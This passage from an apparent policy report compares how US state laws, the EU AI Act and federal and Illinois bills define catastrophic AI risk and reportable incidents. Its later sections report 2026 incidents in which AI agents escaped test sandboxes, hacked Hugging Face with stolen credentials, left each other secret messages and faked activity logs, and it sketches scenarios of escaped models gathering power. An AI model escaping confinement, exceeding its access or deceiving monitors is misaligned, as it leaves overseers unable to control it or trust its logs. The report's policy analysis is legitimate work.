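Or suppose the model corrupts a state's voter register on election day, and 200,000 people are turned away. The attack is on the list and is a single incident. But if rebuilding the database costs $5 million, the damage is only 0.5% of the threshold, because the lost votes don't count toward it. Unlawful surveillance of millions of people wouldn't count toward it either.

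More familiar harms are also missing. Legal Examiner, a legal news site, points out that the Illinois reporting duty does not cover layoffs decided with AI or insurers' automated denials of claims. Lawsuits over such practices are already under way.

Lawmakers can reply that environmental, election and employment law already cover these harms, and that a vote has no agreed dollar value. That is a fair reason to leave these harms out of a total measured in dollars. It doesn't explain why they have no separate threshold, since officials can count people prevented from voting much as they count people injured.

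### Should the list have a catch-all?

A closed list makes a developer's duties predictable. Its framework must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which is hard to do for a danger that nobody has named. SB 1047's catch-all specified how severe a harm had to be but not how it might come about. If a developer guessed wrong about what the catch-all covered, the bill could have kept its model off the market. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed, business groups also complained that some terms in SB 53 were "inherently subjective".

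The committee also described an "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International AI Safety Report*. Rules based on weak evidence may prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. The list is a compromise, since it requires companies to act early on a few dangers that researchers have begun to study and leaves out more speculative ones.

The best argument for a catch-all is that developers often learn about new dangers before legislators do. A company's own tests might show that its model could make the same fatal error in several power grids at once. The company could then foresee the disaster, but the acts would not require it to assess or disclose the risk. Even with a catch-all, the definition would cover only foreseeable risks. Legislatures are also slow. Attackers were misusing ARTEX within weeks of its release, while California's annual review of SB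 53 doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk.

Vagueness was a serious objection to the catch-all in SB 1047, but it has less force against a law that mainly requires disclosure. Lawmakers could limit a new catch-all to risks that a company's own tests have found and that are comparable in severity to the listed harms. The company would then know what it had to disclose, but it might be tempted to test less.

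The statutes don't need a catch-all to cover supervised cyberattacks, which are no longer unforeseen after the warnings of late 2026. The legislatures could add them to the list by name, using the phrase "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" from California's July 2025 draft.

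## How do European law and other American bills draw the same lines?

The European Union's AI Act regulates powerful AI models using the broader term "systemic risk", which can include supervised cyberattacks, mass manipulation and other harms that the three state laws omit. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and it has no closed list of dangerous conduct. In the U.S. Congress, the FRONTIER Act copies most of California's definition, including all three exclusions, but would also stop states from making some of their own rules. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, used a similar definition to protect developers from lawsuits.

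### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a risk must meet three conditions to be systemic. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. And it must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model.

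In Europe, many small harms can therefore count together as a systemic risk. The 20,000 frauds that probably fall outside the state definitions could qualify if they required an advanced model and the same scheme could spread through many products. The harm to voters turned away because of a corrupted register could also count.

The AI Act has no exclusion for public information, but its first condition, that the risk be specific to advanced models, rules out some of the same cases. If any basic chatbot could repeat an old chemical weapons manual from the library, the risk doesn't meet that condition. A plan that only an advanced model could assemble from twenty published papers can meet it, even if every fact in the plan is public. The American exclusion depends instead on whether a matching document exists. The European test is closer to the idea of marginal risk, but harder to apply to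 a particular answer.

The AI Act's rules on systemic risk also apply to more companies. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no revenue threshold. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model with comparable capabilities. It could therefore designate a dangerous model trained cheaply on a larger model's answers, which the state laws do not cover.

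Companies that provide such models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The duty to mitigate is the main difference from SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

### The Code of Practice's list of risks

A definition this open leaves a developer unsure what to test for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives a partial answer. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks:

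- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The cyberattack entry covers a model that makes hacking easier for people, so it has no condition like the one on human oversight that excludes many attacks from the state definitions. The American lists don't include manipulation.

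Signatories must then look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power, and it treats effects that compound or cascade as a sign that a risk is systemic. A company could therefore examine a slow, scattered harm that would never amount to a single incident. But each company decides for itself which of these risks its model poses, so a company that makes little effort may find none.

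The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines a short list of risks that every signatory must cover with a procedure for finding risks that aren't on the list. This weakens the objection that a law must choose between a closed list and an unworkably vague definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, though a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

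### One death is enough to report

The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is also much wider than the American definitions of a critical safety incident. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
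- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death after a chatbot gives bad medical advice could qualify, and so could a chemical plant's poisoning of a river, even if no one is injured. If AI agents shut down a hospital chain under a gang's supervision, the resulting deaths count despite the human supervision.

The code's deadlines for the first report range from 2 days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for harm to property or the environment. A death must be reported within 10 days, which is slower than New York's 72 hours, but the code covers far more deaths.

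This breadth means that providers have to establish whether their model was even indirectly involved in a great many events, and officials may receive many weak reports. A single-incident requirement avoids this problem. Europe has partly contained it by defining reportable incidents separately from systemic risks. A single death can require a report, but it doesn't by itself turn a model's ordinary faults into a systemic risk that the provider must assess before release.

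### Military use and modified models

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The state laws instead exempt only lawful activity of the federal government.

The European exemption applies whatever type of organisation does the work, so a private defence contractor doesn't have to argue that its activity is the government's. The exemption also isn't limited to one government and doesn't require the activity to be lawful. The AI Act doesn't apply to an unlawful military operation, though international and criminal law still do.

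In other respects the European exemption is narrower. Because of the word "exclusively", a company can't use a military contract to escape its duties for a model it also sells to the public. If an army's system is later used for civilian purposes, the AI Act applies to it. Police work is not exempt as such, although some of it may be national security work. The clause refers to AI systems, not the models inside them, so its effect on a model made for one defence ministry is less certain. But it would be strange to exempt the system and regulate the model as if it were on general sale.

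Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties. If the amount of computing power used to train the original is secret, the modifier can use one third of 10^25 operations as the threshold instead.

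In the earlier example, Company A trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would be:

2 × 10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10^25

The volunteers who spent $3,000 on removing the model's safeguards would fall far below the threshold. A publisher that used 4 × 10^25 operations to teach contract law to a model half the size of A's would cross it and become a provider. The rule shares SB 1047's weakness, since it measures effort rather than danger. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications at the time would reach the threshold. The volunteers have no systemic-risk duties under either European or state law, but in Europe A must mitigate the foreseeable risk that somebody will remove the model's safeguards.

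### What the EU can enforce in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, order a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

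The guidelines and the code show how the Commission intends to apply the AI Act, but they aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what "systemic risk" means. European developers and officials therefore face some of the uncertainty that surrounds "single incident" in California, and the penalties in Europe are much larger.

### The FRONTIER Act's definition

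The first federal proposal was the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 to collect comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft largely followed the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk but did not require the harm to arise from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Deaths spread over many incidents could therefore have counted together.

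In July the two sponsors turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill restored the single-incident requirement. Unlike the state laws, it has a comma before "arising from a single incident", which makes it clearer that the phrase applies to deaths as well as property damage. Its casualty and damage thresholds, three exclusions and rule on lost equity value match California's.

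The bill's list of conduct differs more from the state laws. Its weapons entry adds a "cyber weapon" to the four kinds of weapon in those laws, and it applies whether or not a person supervises the model. So if a gang has a model write new malware and 60 hospital patients die in the attack, the harm could count. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so a developer could argue that agents that break in with stolen passwords and delete files have not used one.

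The same entry replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available", so even simple help can count if people can't get it elsewhere. The separate public-information exclusion disregards what other foundation models provide, but the weapons entry doesn't mention them. A developer could therefore argue that its model's help was publicly available because a rival's chatbot gave the same help to anyone who asked. A court should probably reject this argument because it would defeat the limit in the exclusion, but the drafters could prevent it with a few words.

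The bill defines two kinds of critical safety incident more broadly than the states do. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights must both be reported even if nobody is hurt.

The definition also has heavier consequences than the definition in any of the state laws. The largest developers would need licensed outside assessors to judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Even a severe risk could not justify a suspension if the definition excluded it.

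These emergency orders would also cover fine-tuned copies of the suspended model and new models trained largely on its outputs. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not stop an independent volunteer who has a copy of the weights.

The FRONTIER Act makes this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use other legal powers against a risk that the definition leaves out. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model from foreign nationals, which in practice ended public access. A developer might prefer a broad definition of catastrophic risk, because the bill's notice requirements,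 deadlines and hearing would then apply to more risks.

The bill does not let officials widen the definition later. A new Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The department therefore could not cover smaller models as developers learn to build dangerous ones with less computation.

### Where the federal bills stand

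The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action in September. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Any bill the current Congress has not passed expires when its term ends on 3 January. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce it in a House whose new majority has less reason to accept limits on the states. The Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft.

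### When federal law displaces state law

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states add to it, or it can bar states from regulating a subject at all. A bar makes the exclusions in a federal definition much more important. If Congress requires companies to report a few harms and forbids states to require reports of any others, companies don't have to report the rest.

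The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing of that risk, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act as examples of laws the clause targets. The bill would also stop states from enforcing the laws it covers, and the summary leaves little doubt that the sponsors want it to cover existing acts, though a state could argue that its own act imposes nothing "new".

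The bar on state disclosure and auditing requirements mostly matches the federal duties. It applies to "catastrophic risks" as the bill defines them, so a narrower definition leaves states more authority. Illinois could probably still require developers to publish an assessment of mass fraud, because 20,000 separate frauds are not a catastrophic risk under the bill.

The bar on state rules works differently for incident reporting, where it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", a much broader phrase than the bill's own list of reportable incidents. If California required developers to report any theft of more than $100 million involving their model, the bar would cover that rule. Yet the bill itself would not require a report of even a $300 million theft unless the model had escaped control or the incident met one of the other federal tests. The bar could therefore block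 Governor Newsom's plans to expand incident reporting.

A court might read the phrase more narrowly. The bill's heading for this area refers to frontier AI, and its examples are serious, such as stolen weights and the use of a model to cause "catastrophic harm". But the bill doesn't define "catastrophic harm", and another clause extends the bar to events that merely bear on the potential for it.

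The bill is also unclear about smaller models. The federal duties apply only to frontier developers, while the bar on state rules protects any company that builds or owns an AI model. A state rule on the biological risks of small models might survive because the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models. However, the bar repeatedly refers to "an AI model", which suggests that it covers small models too. If so, a company that distilled a dangerous small model would have no federal duties, and no state could impose any in these three areas.

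The FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that apply to everyone, state rules for people and companies that use AI, and state laws that protect children from AI harms. State attorneys general could also receive the federal reports and sue under the act. The bill has no whistleblower section, but those in California and Illinois would probably remain in force because they concern what employees disclose, not what developers do. Some excluded harms would therefore have no reporting rule, but other laws would still apply to them.

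The Great American AI Act would have displaced much more state law. It would have barred states for three years from keeping or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, general laws, common law remedies and laws on the use of AI would survive. Bullock doubts that the line between development and use would hold. Courts interpreting other federal statutes have looked at a state law's practical effect, to stop states from avoiding preemption by clever drafting. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do.

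On this reading, a state law on chatbots might be barred if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced part of a Texas law that prohibits building AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, while putting no child safety rules in its place. A narrow definition combined with a broad bar on state laws creates this gap. He considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall as written, and says that a bar matched to the federal duties would be a reasonable compromise. The FRONTIER Act's bar comes much closer to that, except on incident reporting, but unlike the draft's, it has no expiry date.

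Supporters want a "single, clear national standard", in the words of *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The draft's three-year bar on state laws had already brought Trahan significant criticism, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The case for uniformity is weaker here than in most fields because the three states already share one definition. It will become stronger if states start to close the gaps in different ways. Bullock's better argument for federal law is that Washington has far more money and expertise for detailed regulation than any state. This supports federal duties, but it doesn't justify barring a state from asking about a harm that federal law doesn't cover.

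### A bill that turns the exclusions around

All the definitions so far impose duties, so a developer gains when a harm falls outside them. The opposite is true when a definition grants protection.

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on 4 February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published and followed a safety protocol and published a transparency report. The bill would therefore have removed liability for negligence, which most victims of an accident would try to prove. OpenAI supported the bill, and critics called it unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

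The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. A frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through one of the four kinds of weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill had no single-incident requirement, no exclusion for public information or government activity, and no rule on lost equity value.

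Each of those omissions favoured developers. Suppose a developer carelessly lets its model repeat the chemical weapon procedure from the library manual, and 150 people die. Under California's exclusion for public information, these deaths would fall outside the definition, and the families could sue for negligence. SB 3444 had no such exclusion, so the developer would have kept its protection. Losses from the 20,000 frauds would have added up to $2 billion, which might have protected the developer from lawsuits by all of the victims, though someone who lost $100,000 in an isolated fraud could still have sued.

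The size threshold also gave developers more protection when more people died, so a negligent developer could have been liable for 99 deaths but not for 100. If 90 people had died when the first families sued and another 15 died during the trial, the developer might have become exempt from liability before the case ended.

Illinois's SB 3444 offered several alternative ways to comply. A company with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. It could also qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. Suppose an unsupervised model makes a grossly careless error that causes a blackout and kills 120 people. SB 3444 covered such errors, but California's SB 53 usually leaves them out. A company that complied with SB 53 might therefore have gained protection in Illinois for a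 disaster that SB 53 never required it to consider.

The argument for a bill like this is that it rewards companies for testing their models and publishing the results. But the bill did not require the safety protocol to be good, as long as the company followed it and was not reckless. Anthropic's 2024 proposal would have held companies liable for poor safety plans, which is nearly the opposite approach.

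SB 3444 never left committee. On 22 May 2026 the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, the last action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Six weeks later, Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois Act, which leaves existing rights to sue intact.

The FRONTIER Act gives a narrower protection of the same type to the licensed assessors who check the largest developers. Nobody could sue an assessor over losses from a catastrophic risk that materialises, except for a death or serious injury caused by the assessor's wilful misconduct. This immunity would not cover harm that fell within an exclusion. After a chemical attack, the developer would therefore have reason to argue that the information was public, and its own assessor would have reason to dispute this.

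The table compares the current state laws with the three other instruments.

| Feature | The three state acts | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the definition | Duties to assess, disclose and report | Duties to assess, mitigate and report | Disclosure, outside assessment and emergency orders | Protection from liability |
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No fixed figure | Same as the state acts | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
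| Single incident | Required | Not required | Required, unlike in the June 2026 draft | Not required |
| Kinds of conduct | Closed list | Open; the code names four risks that signatories always assess | Closed list, with cyber weapons added | Four kinds of weapon, and unsupervised crimes |
| Public information | Excluded | No exclusion, but the risk must be specific to advanced capabilities | Excluded | No exclusion |
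| Government use | Lawful federal activity excluded | Exclusively military, defence or national security systems excluded | Lawful federal activity excluded | No exclusion |
| Other software and modified models | Excluded if the model did not materially contribute | Modifier becomes a provider above one third of the original computing power | Same exclusion; emergency orders can cover modified and distilled models | No exclusion, but the model must cause or materially enable the harm |
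| Lost equity value | Does not count | No rule | Does not count | No rule |
| Status in December 2026 | California's in force; the others take effect on 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines for model providers since August 2026 | Introduced but not enacted | Stalled in committee |

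## Which AI catastrophes do the state laws reach?

The three state laws cover sudden disasters in which a frontier model helps someone use a weapon of mass destruction, attacks without supervision, or escapes its developer's control. They mostly don't cover disasters that people direct, that happen during lawful federal work, or that build up slowly. The incident-reporting rules have a different scope because two of the four kinds of reportable incident don't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. Real events tested both the definition and the reporting rules in 2026, when AI models repeatedly broke out of companies' test environments.

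### Nine scenarios

The table applies the full definition of catastrophic risk to nine scenarios. Each scenario assumes that a frontier developer could have foreseen the risk and that the developer's model contributed materially to the harm. "Counts" means that the risk meets the definition.

| Scenario | Large enough? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? | Exclusion? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
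| A novice follows a model's tailored coaching and releases an engineered virus that kills 2 million people | Yes | Yes, one release | Yes, expert-level help with a biological weapon | No, unless the help closely matches a public source | Counts |
| An unsupervised model releases a self-spreading program that does $20 billion of damage | Yes | Probably | Yes, a cyberattack | No | Counts |
| A gang supervises a model's attack on a water system, and 70 people die | Yes | Yes | Probably not, because people are in charge | No | Probably does not count |
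| The military lawfully uses a model that picks the wrong target, and 80 civilians die | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Lawful federal activity | Does not count |
| Volunteers strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and an unsupervised agent built on it attacks a chemical plant, killing 120 people | Yes | Yes | Yes, a cyberattack | No, because the model contributed materially | Counts, and the duties fall on the original developer |
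| Trading agents set off a crash that cuts share values by $1 trillion | No, lost equity value adds nothing | Probably | No | None needed | Does not count |
| AI gradually replaces people in work and government until they have no influence left | Perhaps, near the end | No | No | None needed | Does not count |
| A model copies itself out of its developer's servers and has so far hurt no one | Yes, if it could still cause a disaster | Yes, if the disaster would be one event | Yes, evading control | No | Counts as a risk, but the developer may not have to report the escape |
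| An escaped model gathers power for several years and then kills everyone | Yes | Probably | Yes, evading control | No | Probably counts |

The size of the harm hardly affects these results. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, expect an AI catastrophe to involve at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They find this consistent with both SB 53 and the most severe tier of China's natural disaster plan. Most disasters that people would call catastrophic easily meet that threshold. Of the nine scenarios, only the market crash clearly does not.

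### Was the virus a weapon?

A developer could raise two objections even to the engineered pandemic, which looks like the easiest case. The first is that a virus might spread for two years through a hundred countries, so each infection is a separate incident, much as New York's highest court treated each exposure to asbestos. That argument should fail because the list refers to the "release" of a biological weapon, which most naturally means that the release is the incident and the infections are its consequences. If each infection were a separate incident, almost no contagious weapon would qualify.

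The other objection works better when the pandemic starts by accident. Vaccine researchers might use a frontier model to make a flu virus spread more easily so that they can prepare for such a strain, and the virus might leak and kill 2 million people. The acts don't define "weapon", and the word ordinarily means something a person makes or uses to do harm. On that reading, the list doesn't cover the leak, even though the model gave the same help and the same number of people died. California's instruction to construe its act liberally somewhat supports calling any pathogen this deadly a weapon, but that stretches the word a long way. Europe's code of practice avoids the problem by naming accidents as well as attacks.

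The developer would probably have examined the danger before release anyway, because a model that can guide a careful scientist can usually do the same for a terrorist. But after the leak, the developer might have no duty to report the model's role to the state.

### Extinction and permanent loss of control

The definition has one casualty threshold and no higher tier for human extinction, so a risk of 8 billion deaths brings the same duties as a risk of 51. A company may set several levels of danger in its framework, and it decides whether any of them concerns human survival.

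Whether an extinction risk counts depends on how the extinction would happen. The risk would count if a terrorist used a model's expert help to release an engineered virus, as in the first scenario. A takeover by an escaped model probably counts too, though the single-incident requirement makes this less certain. The model might copy itself to outside computers in its first month, earn money and recruit helpers for three years, and attack only in the fourth year. A developer could describe that as a long campaign rather than a single incident, and California's legislature deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct" that would have covered a campaign. But if the final attack killed most of the victims, that attack would be a single incident involving a model that had evaded control.

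The definitions give an odder result for nuclear war. A model that helps generals plan a launch is arguably giving expert-level assistance in the "release" of a nuclear weapon. The federal exclusion takes this risk out of the definition if the generals are American and act lawfully, but the risk can count if they serve another country. A developer would then have to consider the foreign generals' use of its model but not the American generals' lawful use.

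Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, would not count as a catastrophic risk even if it ended in extinction. People hand over control willingly, so no model has to evade anyone. The definition might apply to a last stage in which people died because AI systems refused to give control back, but a risk assessment at that point would come too late to change much.

Humanity could also lose control permanently without anyone dying, for example if an AI system took over every important decision but kept people fed and healthy. The casualty threshold would not be met, so the risk would count only if more than $1 billion of property was lost in a single incident. That might well happen, since an AI system trying to take over would need money and data centres and might steal them. The takeover would then qualify as a catastrophe because of the stolen property rather than the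 end of human self-government.

Even a route on the list counts only if the risk is "foreseeable and material". The acts don't specify whether a risk is material because it is likely, because it is large, or because of both together. The difference is enormous for extinction. Take a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone and a 1-in-10 chance of killing 60 people:

8 billion × 1/10,000 = 800,000 expected deaths

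60 × 1/10 = 6 expected deaths

A developer that considers only likelihood could leave out the first risk and assess the second. Because the acts concern catastrophes, a court should prefer a reading that considers both likelihood and severity. But experts disagree widely about how likely an AI takeover is, and a developer that honestly puts the chance near zero can leave it out of its assessment. Incident reporting can't make up for a weak assessment of extinction risk, because there would be no survivors to report the event.

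### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer must also report "critical safety incidents", some of which don't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. All three states use the same four kinds of incident. The table is based on the text in AGORA.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | Does it depend on the definition of catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authority | A death or any bodily injury | No |
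| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm, probably above the definition's thresholds | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | A death or any bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes |

The 50-person threshold, the single-incident requirement, the list of conduct and the three exclusions do not apply to incidents involving model weights or loss of control. A developer must therefore file a report if an escaped model interferes with a hotel's lifts and one guest breaks a wrist, but normally has nothing to report if the model deletes $900 million of data and injures nobody.

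The other two kinds use the whole definition of catastrophic risk, including its exclusions. A model might deceive its developer to hide that it is helping a gang with closely supervised hacking. The deception is serious, but the risk it increases is probably not a catastrophic risk, so the developer would not have to report it. The same would be true if the model concealed a scheme to drive down share prices.

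The wording also leaves doubt about attacks that partly fail. Suppose a developer has correctly identified a catastrophic risk of biological attack, and an attacker then uses its model to make a weapon that kills 12 people instead of thousands. One could say that the risk has materialised, but with less harm than feared. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read this kind of incident as requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Their reading is more natural, but under it the developer would not have to report a biological attack that came close to a disaster.

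According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis from September 2025, the final amendments narrowed "certain categories" of incident to those that actually result in harm. These were presumably the categories involving model weights and loss of control, which now require an injury. Wiener made this change in the same round of amendments that added the exclusions, and it mattered more for the events of 2026 than any of the exclusions did.

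### The escapes of 2026

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the best-known escape, which began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets, might hold the test answers, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.

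Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose models were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified the models as its own.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, later investigated. According to Mission Local, their report found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, and at OpenAI's request they agreed not to judge how well its safeguards had worked.

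OpenAI had paused another unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. KQED also described a test in April, when a researcher challenged an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape its isolated environment and report back. The model succeeded, then found a way to the wider internet. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies, and Meta disclosed similar break-ins. Reuters tied OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. In September OpenAI disclosed six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

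By November, a press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), referred to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

### Did anyone have to report them?

State officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic, Meta and German incidents either.

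That conclusion is easy to accept for three of the four kinds of incident, because nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining kind, deception, requires the model to use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a manner that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

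In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the first condition held, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every means available to solve the task. The faked logs and secret messages came to light in late August, after Snow had given the state's view. They make deception much easier to argue.

The second condition excludes only tests designed to bring out the deception itself, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment. KQED therefore read the exclusion too broadly when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena also thought the attack arguably met the second condition. The Mythos case is different because the researcher had asked for a breakout, though not for everything the model did afterwards.

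The third condition is the most difficult. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds something to the possible harm, and that this attack fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But the condition concerns risk, not the harm already done. Hundreds of agents together broke into a company without anyone telling them to, and the same abilities directed at hospitals could kill people. The definition lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from control.

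The August findings make the argument that OpenAI had a duty to report stronger than it looked in July, but a court could still rule either way. OpenAI had little reason to choose the broader reading, because reporting the attack under this heading would have meant telling the state that its own model had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena object more generally that the acts make the duty to report depend on whether a model deceived anyone or became more dangerous, when officials often need a report to find that out. A developer that investigates less may therefore have less to disclose.

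The state could also have learned of the escapes through OpenAI's own assessments. Large developers' frameworks must address internal models that circumvent oversight, so an honest assessment after July should have covered what OpenAI's agents had done. But the state receives only a periodic summary of these assessments, and the public cannot obtain that summary under California's public records law.

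### SB 53's first year

Nobody outside the government can say how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. Incident reports are exempt from the public records law. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with only anonymised and aggregated information. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but that is not the same as filing a report under the act.

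Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also said it was no secret that, when the act passed, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for reporting an incident. By her account, a lack of incident reports at the emergency office could mean either that companies were breaking the law or that it didn't require them to report anything.

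The best-documented disputes of the year concerned companies' own frameworks instead. In February, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. In September, the group filed a second complaint, alleging that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

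Both complaints rest on OpenAI's promises, so neither requires a court to decide what counts as a catastrophe. They suggest that SB 53 is easier to use against a company that breaks a clear promise than against one that suffers an alarming incident. The first complaint also shows the weakness of this approach, because OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and then offered its own interpretation.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also accused OpenAI of making agents without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). Even if Bonta is right, the attack would be a catastrophic risk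 under SB 53 only if the foreseeable harm were also large enough.

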